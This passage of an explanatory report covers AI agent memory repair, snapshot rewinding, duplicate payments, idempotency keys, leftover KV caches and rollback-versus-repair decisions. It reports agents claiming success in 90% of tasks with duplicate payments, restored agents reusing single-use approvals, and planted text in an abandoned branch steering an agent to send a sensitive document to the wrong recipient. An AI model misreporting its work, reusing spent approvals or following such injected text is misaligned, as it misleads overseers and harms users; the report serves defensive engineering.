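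The agents had to find the bad rule before they could repair it, so the results don't show how well they would do if someone pointed the rule out to them. They also started the repair with the memory as it was just after the rule was stored. In the invoice example, that would be May 30, before the agent had written the summary or the procedure. A repair on July 13 would probably be harder.

### Records that stay after they are revoked

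Some memory systems mark an outdated fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history and makes the change easy to reverse. Marking a fact protects the agent only if the system then stops giving the agent that record.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the results to a language model that had to choose an action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed the company to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. They used nine language models and ran each combination ten times.

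Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 when set to include expired records both returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement, even though it was correctly marked as no longer valid. The language models then followed the old policy in 43.1% of trials. Filtering out the marked records before the models saw them reduced this to zero. Mem0 applies such a filter by default.

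Telling the models to ignore outdated policies helped much less, reducing the rate only to 37.2%. The models saw the text of both policies but not the marks, so they couldn't tell which one was current.

A filter also works only if the old record has been marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied the policies as ordinary text and left each system to detect the contradiction, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee never marked the old policy as revoked. Graphiti did so in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't expose the mark to the programs that use it, so they can't filter by it.

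Shen and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a program that withholds the older of any two retrieved records that conflict. With Mem0, it prevented every unsafe action even when nothing was marked, but in one setup it also withheld 6 of 24 current records. An early version used the order of the search results to guess which record was older. With a system that supplied no dates, this version hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

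Even a perfect filter for revoked records can leave behind what an agent has derived from them. In a further test with Graphiti, the researchers took cases in which an agent had followed the old policy and saved its decision directly as a new record. They then filtered out the old policy, but the saved decision remained because nobody had revoked it. New agents given related tasks chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third.

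The effect was much smaller when the decision went through Graphiti's usual process for adding information. Graphiti kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current records, and the filtered rate was between 7.5% and 12.8%. The risk is therefore greatest for applications that deliberately log their agents' decisions and let later agents consult the log.

Asking another agent for a second opinion doesn't solve the problem if both agents read the same memory. In runs without the filter where one agent had followed the revoked policy, a reviewer made the same choice 96.3% of the time, even though it had its own question and couldn't see the first agent's reasoning.

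### Comparison with a database

In a relational database, programmers can declare that one record depends on another. For example, each supplier has an identifying number, or key, and each invoice stores its supplier's key. A single query can then find every invoice for supplier 7. Programmers can also set the database to block the deletion of a supplier that still has invoices, or to delete the invoices along with the supplier.

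An agent's memory can work in much the same way if it consists of separate text entries, each with a permanent identifier, saved versions and a list of sources. A team can then restore one entry or search for everything that cites it. The list of sources is needed because saved versions show how an entry changed but not which sources the agent used to write it. Ding and colleagues note that the public controls of products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code let users inspect and edit memories but rarely show where a derived memory came from.

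A database can check that an invoice's supplier exists, but it can't check that an agent's list of sources is complete. In Chae and colleagues' tests, 79% of the links that the language model recorded were real, and it recorded 69% of the real links. Even with the sources listed, rebuilding an agent's memory is less predictable than rebuilding data in a database. A database can recalculate a sales total with the same formula and get an exact answer, while a model that rewrites a summary may choose different facts or introduce a new error.

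The comparison fails for free-text summaries with no recorded sources, because a query has no keys to follow. A team can search for the supplier's name or for text with a similar meaning, but the invoice agent's procedure may contain only the old account number.

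## Can an agent be rewound without repeating what it did in the world?

Repairing an agent's memory helps with its later tasks. If an agent goes wrong in the middle of a task, a developer may instead want to return it to an earlier step and let it try again. Many agent frameworks (the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls) can do this by restoring the agent's own state, but they can't take back a payment or message it has already sent. The restored agent may have no record of the payment or message and may send it again.

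### Snapshots and rewinding

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, saves a snapshot of the agent's state at every step. A developer can continue from any snapshot, with or without changing the state. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, LangGraph doesn't rerun the steps before the snapshot, because it has already saved their results. It reruns every later step, including model calls and requests to other services, and the results may differ. LangChain's *Time travel* warns that continuing from a snapshot doesn't reverse sent messages or database writes, and advises developers to check for such effects first.

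Google's Agent Development Kit keeps the full log of a session when a developer rewinds it. If a user has made requests A, B and C and the developer rewinds to the point before B, the software restores the session's state and files to that point and leaves B and C out of what it later sends to the model. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* states that this doesn't restore data shared between sessions, and that the developer is responsible for restoring any outside system. It also advises against rewinding an active session, because the software doesn't save all the changes in a single transaction.

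Rewinding an agent may not restore every file, even on the same computer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind restores files that the agent edited directly, but not files changed by commands it ran.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Ordinary programs can already repeat a request safely by attaching an idempotency key, which is a unique identifier for that request. If the reply to a payment request gets lost, for example, the program sends the request again with the same key. The server finds the key in its records and returns the original result instead of processing the payment again.

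This works only if the program sends the same key. An ordinary program can save the key or calculate it the same way each time, but a restored agent composes its request anew. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user has asked to transfer $500 to Bob:

1. The framework saves a snapshot.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the transfer, and the bank pays Bob $500.
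3. A receipt service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the snapshot from before the transfer.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and sends the transfer again. The bank finds no match, so it pays another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary payments.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs restored from a snapshot produced a duplicate, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The restores therefore caused the duplicates, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers placed each snapshot just before the irreversible action.

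Making the model always choose its most likely next word would not reliably prevent it from acting differently after a rewind. Chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, which sometimes changes the model's choice.

Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph ran tools again when it resumed a task, CrewAI sent duplicate e-mails, and n8n repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some reports did not involve restoring a snapshot. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran again after a user had approved it. The survey is therefore better evidence that agents repeat actions than that restores are the usual cause.

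### Keeping the same key

In Bob's case, the agent generated its reference number after the snapshot. If the framework had generated the number earlier and saved it in the snapshot, the restored agent could have sent the same number and the bank would have recognised it.

Experiments on ordinary retries support this. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports on 25,930 simulated tasks in which agents used services such as billing and e-mail while faults interrupted their requests. The agents were never restored to an earlier state, so they still had a record of what they had sent. The duplicate rate fell from 28% when only some of the services accepted idempotency keys to 4% when every service that needed a key accepted one.

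The remaining duplicates came from agents that had not used a key consistently. In tests where the original request was delayed, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries where the agent had sent no key the first time did. Two agents changed the key when they retried, and both caused duplicates. A restored agent that makes up a new key risks a duplicate in the same way.

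An agent could instead check whether a payment already exists before sending it again. The most capable models usually did this. They caused duplicate payments in 0.5% of tasks when only the reply had been lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way, because they found no payment and sent another request.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent that keeps finding no payment always sends another request within T minutes of the timeout, and a new payment takes λ minutes to appear in the records. If the original request takes effect more than

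T + λ

minutes after the timeout, every check before the retry will find nothing, and the customer will pay twice. Waiting longer helps if delays are short and predictable. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and 2 hours, a program that waited an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of tasks.

Agents caused fewer duplicates with a service that gave them no way to check whether an action had gone through. The most capable models caused duplicates in 13% of tasks with that service, compared with 28 to 31% with services that they could check but that accepted no key. They usually asked a human operator when they had nothing to look up. Li's simulated operator knew exactly what had happened, so a real one might help less.

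Agents also rarely reported these errors. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Approvals that come back

Restoring a snapshot can also give an agent back a permission it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that receives a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and uses it to do so. If the framework restores a snapshot from just after the approval, the agent has the approval again and no record of using it. A server that checks only whether an approval is genuine will accept it a second time, even for a different customer. This happened in both of the researchers' trials. A server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

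That list has to survive the rollback. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other credentials, reported that a single-use token reappeared when Vault's own database was restored from a snapshot.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new action with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the agent tried to send Bob the same $500, ACRFence would return the recorded result without contacting the bank. If the agent tried to pay someone else, ACRFence would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch. It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse an approval.

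The paper doesn't test an implementation of ACRFence, and it acknowledges that the comparing model could make mistakes. For example, if a user wants to send Bob $500 twice and the restore comes between the two transfers, ACRFence might wrongly treat the second as a repeat of the first.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CapLease that keeps a rewound agent from repeating actions by tracking what the user has confirmed. It creates a permanent record of each confirmation, including how many times the agent may act on it. If the user confirms a transfer twice, the agent can make it twice and no more, however often it asks. CapLease calculates the idempotency key from this record, so the agent doesn't have to remember or invent one.

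Xu and colleagues measured how often agents propose an equivalent action again when the outcome of the original is uncertain. Agents did so in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was highest, at 58%, when the confirmation of success was lost, and lowest, at 24%, when the agent restarted or handed the task to another agent.

CapLease was then killed and restarted at various points in 12,000 tests. No action happened twice if the receiving service honoured the key, but duplicates returned when the service ignored it. CapLease can stop an agent from using a permission too often, but it can't guarantee that a retry is safe if a payment's outcome is unknown and the bank doesn't recognise keys.

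CapLease must also detect when two differently worded calls are for the same action. A simple comparison missed 13.9% of equivalent pairs. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9% and never treated two different actions as the same in 324 test pairs.

### Reading a log back and running the model again

An event log lets a developer rebuild an agent's state without repeating its actions. The system Nakajima describes saves each model response under a code calculated from the whole request, including the instructions, the messages and the list of available tools. When a replay reaches a model call, the system recalculates the code and uses the saved response that matches it. It handles tool calls similarly. One example run, which researched three companies, involved 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and replaying it requires no new calls.

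OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for programming agents, also resumes work from a log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the toolkit saves each event as a file and reads the files back in order. In tests on 433 conversations, this took a median of 4.1 milliseconds, while a single model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

After a crash, OpenHands also looks for actions with no recorded result. The log can't show whether such an action took effect. L3M, an agent system built at Amazon, records each action before starting it, so no action goes entirely unrecorded. But Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *L3M* that performing an action and recording its result are still separate operations. If the system crashes between them, someone has to find out what happened, or the agent needs a safe way to retry. A cash machine saves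 its records before it pays out because of the same gap.

A replay reproduces what the agent did, but it can't show what the agent would have done if an early event had been different. Suppose an agent misreads a price as $500 at step 10, and its next 20 requests to the model include that price. If a developer corrects it to $50, the requests no longer match the log, and the recorded answers no longer apply. The model has to answer again, and the agent may do something quite different. When the bank in the earlier example replayed its log without the wrong deposit, it could calculate the new balance by addition, but there is no such formula for an agent's next action.

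Nakajima's system handles this by forking the run. It copies the log up to the chosen event, then calls the model and tools live from there. If a developer changes step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onward need new calls. Those steps can affect the world again. If the original run ordered goods at step 160, the new run may order them too, and the original order still stands.

Forking is also an imperfect way to measure a correction's effect. Because a model's answers vary, a developer would need several runs with the correction and several without it. Unlike a replay, a fork also requires that the original model still be available.

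### Does rewinding help agents finish their work?

Nakajima doesn't measure whether these features help agents complete tasks, but *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so for a system that lets an agent rewind itself. The system saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier snapshot and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files together and adds the note to the conversation.

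The main test consisted of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program identified the first requirement the work had not met. Agents using GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when they could only continue from where they were, and 87.8% when they could rewind.

One task shows why. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. In each of the following attempts, a wrong setting or a similar mistake got in the way:

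- An agent that could only continue overwrote the damaged files. It later made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals.
- An agent that started again from the beginning after each failure got the original files back every time, but also lost its repairs. It made 26 fresh attempts and never met all the requirements.
- An agent with AgentRewind also overwrote the files, then went back to just before the mistake. It kept its repairs, used the right setting and completed the task.

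The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks may suit AgentRewind particularly well, because many of them involve operations that are hard to undo, such as overwriting source files. But the researchers continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point both with and without AgentRewind, and agents completed 30% with it and 8% without.

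Zhuang and colleagues also tested versions of AgentRewind with one part missing.

| What happened when the agent rewound | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Conversation and files restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, but conversation kept | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files restored, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation restored and note added, but files kept | 43.9% |
| No rewinding available | 62.2% |

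Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than never rewinding. The agent then works from a conversation that doesn't match the files in its workspace. Leaving out the note was also worse than never rewinding, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistakes.

AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes to outside services, so the same kind of mismatch can arise. It doesn't repeat requests from before the chosen snapshot, because it reads their results from its log. The risk comes from requests made after the snapshot, which have taken effect but no longer appear in the restored conversation. Listing them in the agent's note would make sense, but Zhuang and colleagues don't test this.

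### Leftovers on the inference server

An application can restore the conversation and files correctly while the server that runs the model still holds data computed from the abandoned branch. For each token a model processes, it computes numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens. Servers often keep these numbers in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation every turn. If the application deletes a branch from the conversation but the session keeps its old cache, the model's next answer still depends on the deleted text.

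Cached data from an abandoned branch of a conversation can change what an agent does later. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, August 2026), an agent had to send a sensitive document and was allowed to send it only to the finance desk. In a branch that the application later abandoned, the agent had read a text naming a different recipient. The application removed this branch from the conversation but kept the cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent then sent the document to the other recipient, although the name no longer appeared anywhere in the request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) cites this finding.

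To check that the cache caused the errors, Zhang and Yang repeated all 63 cases with the same new text but a cache rebuilt from the corrected conversation, and the agent made none. The errors also disappeared when they replaced the recipient's name in the cached text with neutral words, keeping the text the same length.

The 63 cases combined seven open models with three sources for the misleading text and three degrees of forcefulness. They were not a sample of real use, so a company shouldn't expect the same error rate of 25 in 63. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. Forceful wording made errors more likely, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 7 of the 21 cases where the text merely mentioned one.

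A framework's own rollback feature didn't prevent the fault. When Zhang and Yang abandoned the branch through LangGraph, five of the models still made errors in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph had correctly restored the conversation, which is all it guarantees. In a separate test without LangGraph, telling the same five models to distrust rejected content reduced errors only to 14 of 45 cases. The dependable remedies were to rebuild the cache, cut it back to where the branch began, or restore a copy saved before the branch.

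The fault occurs only if a session keeps its own cache after the rollback. Some widely used serving programs, such as vLLM, reuse cached numbers only for text that is in the new request, so deleted text has no effect. Zhang and Yang list the caches of commercial providers as unknown, and a customer who can't see a provider's cache can't check directly for the fault.

Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend recording which cache and which versions of the files, conversation and memory belong to each snapshot. A rollback should restore all of these together but leave the log of actions and approvals untouched, in a store the agent can't change. They tested such records on 240 simulated runs, introducing faults such as leftover caches and reused approvals into half of them. The full records revealed 98.3% of the faults, while a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7%.

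## When should a team go back, and when should it repair forward?

A team that can restore an agent's files, conversation, memory and cache together must still choose between doing so and rolling forward by releasing a fix. Software engineers have argued about this choice since at least 2011. With AI systems, the fix may require more training, which takes longer than editing code and has less certain results.

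### The engineers' dispute

McKinley, whose cache kept crashing after a rollback, also objects that programmers take more foolish risks when they believe they can quickly reverse a mistake, and that in an emergency they may press the rollback button without thinking. Before reversing a large release, someone would have to check that each of its many changes is safe to reverse. McKinley thinks it is easier to be sure about one small correction.

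Repairing forward works best when releases are small and quick. McKinley (2016), in *No Way Out But Through*, describes how programmers at Etsy, an online marketplace, came to release code dozens of times a day. A new fault usually comes from the last thing that changed, so it is much easier to find when the last release changed a handful of lines rather than thousands. McKinley's own company sold a tool that finished a release in two or three minutes, but the tool still used blue-green deployment every time.

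Forward repair becomes harder as a site grows. A reliability engineer who writes as josvisser worked on a large site where building and releasing a new version had become slow. One week a release began causing errors, and the programmers who wrote the faulty code were asleep nine time zones away. josvisser restored the last known-good version, the first rollback in the site's ten-year history. Colleagues were outraged because their changes would reach users a week late. Rolling back eventually became the site's default.

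Google's engineers treat rollbacks as normal. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) explains that a team there rolls back first and investigates afterwards. A programmer who has to write a fix under pressure is likely to make mistakes, and Google has often seen hurried fixes fail or make things worse. In *Rolling Forward and Other Deployment Myths*, Bird (2011) calls it irresponsible to release software without a tested way to roll it back.

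Bird works on business systems that process thousands of transactions a second and connect to hundreds of other companies. Bird says that recovering from a failure there means unravelling chains of transactions between companies, which restoring old code can't do. This gives teams good reason to want to be able to roll back, but rollback alone won't be enough.

The sources disagree mostly because they have different kinds of release in mind. McKinley is writing about releases that have already written data the old version can't handle, while Google and Amazon are writing about releases they have prepared for rollback. AWS describes this preparation as avoiding "one-way doors". Hilton doesn't assume that a rollback will work either, and advises teams that haven't done one for a few weeks to try one while nothing is wrong. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* similarly warns that emergency measures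 won't work if nobody uses them regularly.

The choice therefore depends largely on how much data people and programs have written since the release, and on whether the team has practised going back. McKinley's argument gives a team no strong reason to leave users with a faulty version if there is little new data and the team has practised recently. But when a lot of data has been written and nobody has tried going back, there is no strong reason in Hilton's argument to expect the old version to work.

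### GitHub's 43 seconds

On October 21, 2018, technicians replacing faulty equipment at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, cut off its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, the software that manages its databases responded by making the West Coast copies the main ones. When the connection came back, GitHub's programs began saving all new data to the West Coast copies.

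By the time engineers were working out how to restore the original arrangement, the West Coast databases had been taking writes for nearly 40 minutes. The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest groups of servers. Each coast had data that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back.

GitHub decided to keep those writes and repair forward. It knew this would make the site unusable for many people, because programs on the East Coast would have to send most database requests across the country. It also paused some services, such as the automatic messages it sends to other companies' programs, to protect data it had already received.

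To repair forward, GitHub had to rebuild the East Coast databases from backups and copy in the new writes from the West Coast before switching back. It made backups every four hours and tested restoring them at least daily, but it had never needed to rebuild a whole group of servers this way. Moving and loading several terabytes took hours. The main databases were back on the East Coast after about 12 hours, but dozens of read-only copies were still hours out of date, and they fell further behind as people in Europe and the United States started work. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes.

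GitHub says it lost no user data, although its staff were still reconciling the stranded East Coast writes by hand when it published the report. It dropped about 200,000 of the paused messages because they had expired in the queue.

The forward repair restored the original arrangement and kept the new data. It was slow because of the amount of data to carry over, which grew for as long as the site kept accepting writes. Making the site read-only in the first few minutes would have limited the amount, but GitHub doesn't discuss that option in its account.

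### Why the choice is different for a model

An old program or model gives the same output for the same input however long it has been in storage, but the right answer for a model may have changed in the meantime. A fraud detector trained last year, for example, may miss a type of fraud that appeared in the spring. Researchers call such a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers concept drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) warns that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model that was retrained because of its known faults.

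Retraining is also slower than patching code. A programmer who finds a wrong line can often fix and test it the same day. A team that retrains a model on recent data needs examples with correct answers, and those may arrive late. A bank, for instance, doesn't know which loans will fail until months after it makes them. The team must then test the new model, and may have to wait for more answers to do so.

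Sadeghian and colleagues estimate the length of the whole cycle. In a simplified form, it is

(d + 0.7w) + (d + a/0.2) + (d + b),

where d is the delay before a correct answer arrives and w is the number of examples in the training period, 70% of which must have answers. The new model first handles a fifth of requests until a of its predictions have answers, then all requests until b more do. With their standard values of d = 800, w = 2,700, a = 300 and b = 600, the cycle takes

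2,690 + 2,300 + 1,400 = 6,390 predictions.

A service that makes 1,000 predictions a day would need more than six days. The result is also uncertain, because retraining can introduce negative flips as well as remove the fault. A change to the system prompt is closer to a code patch, and OpenAI used one to address GPT-4o's sycophancy before rolling the model back.

Engineers often end an incident without rolling back or repairing forward. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined serious incidents at Microsoft up to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Engineers ended 15.2% of them with a rollback and 7.6% with a code fix, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. They ended others by changing settings or with improvised measures, such as limiting one customer's requests. The study doesn't report how many attempted rollbacks failed.

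It does show that faults in these services are harder to notice. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other services, and incidents took 72% longer on average to bring under control. If a service keeps state, each extra hour adds to what a rollback would lose.

### Two decision rules and their results

Sadeghian and colleagues propose a rule for when to retrain a model, alert a person or roll back. The system retrains the model only if a detector finds that the data has changed, enough correct answers are available, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If the detector finds a change but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

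A retrained model has to pass the two trial stages in the formula above. The system goes back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse than the old one or worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data looks corrupted. After a rollback, the system blocks retraining for a while. If corrupted data was the cause, the block normally lasts until the data is clean again, since retraining sooner could teach the next model the same errors.

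The researchers tested the rule on 13 streams of tabular data, such as weather records and airline flights. A policy earned one point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback. The rule sometimes did worse than simpler policies, which the researchers had not expected. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the loss from one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a fixed schedule or whenever the detector fired. Removing the trials and the rollback from the rule raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials had rejected many models that would have done well.

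The full rule beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing) on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining fell within a certain range. On one of these streams, that range was 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. The rule also did badly on a stream with subtly corrupted data, where rollback should have been most useful. It rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but its score was about 8% lower than a policy that retrained whenever the detector fired and never rolled back.

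These results are a good argument against elaborate rollback rules where mistakes do little harm and retraining is easy. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can send money, because the scoring counted every wrong prediction equally.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, studied a case where some faults are dangerous. They simulated a robot arm whose skills, such as grasping an object, receive new versions. Their system asks four questions about each version:

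- Can the existing software still call it? If not, the system rejects it.
- Do the safety rules cover everything it can do? If not, the system rejects it or asks a person.
- Does it behave as expected? If not, it stays in a test environment.
- Can the system still recover if it fails? If this is doubtful, it may run only under restrictions.

The last question is easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but skips the step that aligns the gripper. Each movement is within the safety rules, but the rollback procedure depends on the skipped step. Versions that pass the checks first run in isolation, then run alongside the old version without controlling the arm, and finally take control of it under monitoring.

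In the last of six rounds of upgrades, 60% of new versions led to unsafe behaviour when they replaced the old ones immediately, and none did with the checks. The arm completed 65.5% of its tasks with no upgrades, 72.9% with immediate replacement and 67.4% with the checks, so the checked system kept only about a quarter of the average improvement. The difference in completion rates between immediate replacement and checked upgrades could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

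When conditions changed after an upgrade, rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts. Qin and colleagues calculate that it would have succeeded in 58.3% without the recovery check, but they based this on records of the full system and didn't rerun the test. They also designed the faulty versions to fail the kinds of checks they were testing, and their simulator can instantly restore the robot arm's position, which a real robot can't do. They argue that the same checks would suit new model checkpoints, but they haven't tried this.

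### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a company's agent handles e-mails from suppliers, and a new model turns out to make mistakes that cost $500 an hour. Going back takes one hour. Repairing the model takes 24. The agent writes useful notes all day, and replacing an hour's worth of lost notes would cost $200. If the company finds the fault T hours after the release, the remaining costs are

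going back: 500 × 1 + 200T

repairing forward: 500 × 24 = 12,000.

Going back is cheaper until T reaches 57.5 hours. The table also shows the cost if the old model can use the new model's notes, so the company loses none of them.

| Fault found after | Go back, losing the notes | Go back, keeping the notes | Repair forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $1,700 | $500 | $12,000 |
| 1 day | $5,300 | $500 | $12,000 |
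| 4 days | $19,700 | $500 | $12,000 |

Keeping the notes usable therefore matters more than making the switch faster. The third column is somewhat optimistic, because a faulty model may have written some bad notes that the company would have to find and correct.

A quick partial fix favours repairing forward. If a change to the prompt cuts the harm to $100 an hour, repairing forward costs $2,400. Going back and losing the notes is then cheaper only for the first 11.5 hours.

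The chance that a rollback fails has little effect on the break-even point if the failure is harmless. Suppose one attempt in five fails, and the company notices within the hour, loses no notes and starts the repair. The break-even point then moves from 57.5 to about 57 hours. But a failed rollback can also do harm that nobody would have included in the calculation beforehand, as when Knight Capital's attempt spread its fault from one server to all eight. The main reason to rehearse a rollback is to find dangers like that one.

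Some losses also have no obvious price. GitHub put the integrity of its users' data first and accepted hours of disruption, without weighing the two in dollars.

### A release plan for an agent with memory

The same company could prepare for a new model by taking the steps below. Most are established practice for ordinary software, but evidence from AI systems supports only some of them.

| Day | Step | Evidence |
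|---|---|---|
| −14 | Update the old agent to read the new memory format | Software practice, plus a small test with AI notes |
| −7 | Log every payment and message outside the agent | Experiments with simulated agents |
| −3 | Rehearse the return | Software practice, extrapolated to AI memory |
| 0 | Give the new model 5% of suppliers | Software practice, with mixed results for models |
| 3 | Give it nearly all suppliers, but keep the old model running | Software practice, extrapolated to agents |
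| 7 | Rehearse again with real notes | Extrapolated |
| 14 | Stop promising a return | Software practice, but the date is a judgement |

**Memory.** The company first updates the old agent to read the new format, two weeks before anything writes it. This follows the two-phase method, which Hilton also recommends. Facts such as account numbers and end dates go into fixed fields, which both models in Goyal and Ray's test could share. Each note also records its sources and the model that wrote it. The company keeps the original e-mails so the old model can write its own notes if it can't use the new model's.

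For an outside action such as a payment, the software around the agent, not the model, creates an idempotency key and saves it in a log that rollbacks don't change. Li's experiments and those of Xu and colleagues support this approach, as long as the bank uses the keys to avoid processing the same payment twice. After a rollback, the old model can check the log to see which payments its successor has already made.

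Before the release, the company rehearses going back to the old model. It runs the new model on copies of last month's e-mails, with payments switched off, and lets it write notes. It then gives the old model a copy of those notes and checks whether it handles a set of test e-mails as well with them as with its own notes. The rehearsal should cover every step of the return: stopping the new model from writing, restoring the old weights, prompt and settings together, clearing any leftover cache, and restarting open sessions.

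**Release.** The first 5% of suppliers have their own memory folder, so a fault in the new model can't spread through the notes about everyone else. From day 3 the old model continues to serve a few suppliers, so the company can see that it still works and compare the new model with it. If the company rents its models, it first has to confirm that the provider will keep the old one available until day 14.

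The plan also names a person who may order the return without first finding the cause. If someone suspects a serious fault, the named person first pauses payments and new notes. This is an extrapolation from GitHub's outage, where the data to be saved kept growing while engineers decided what to do.

The promise to keep the return possible has an end date because, until then, the company must run two models and avoid any memory feature that the old one can't use. Hilton suggests that teams assume any service they depend on may go back by one version, so other teams at the company should not build on anything that only the new model can do until that date. Two weeks is a guess, which the company can correct after the day 7 rehearsal. If the old model already does poorly with the new notes, the company should bring the date forward or have the old model rewrite them.

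After day 14, the company keeps the old checkpoint in storage but no longer keeps the agent's memory compatible with it. If a fault appears on day 20, the company repairs forward, starting with whatever it can change within the hour, such as the prompt or the agent's permission to make payments.
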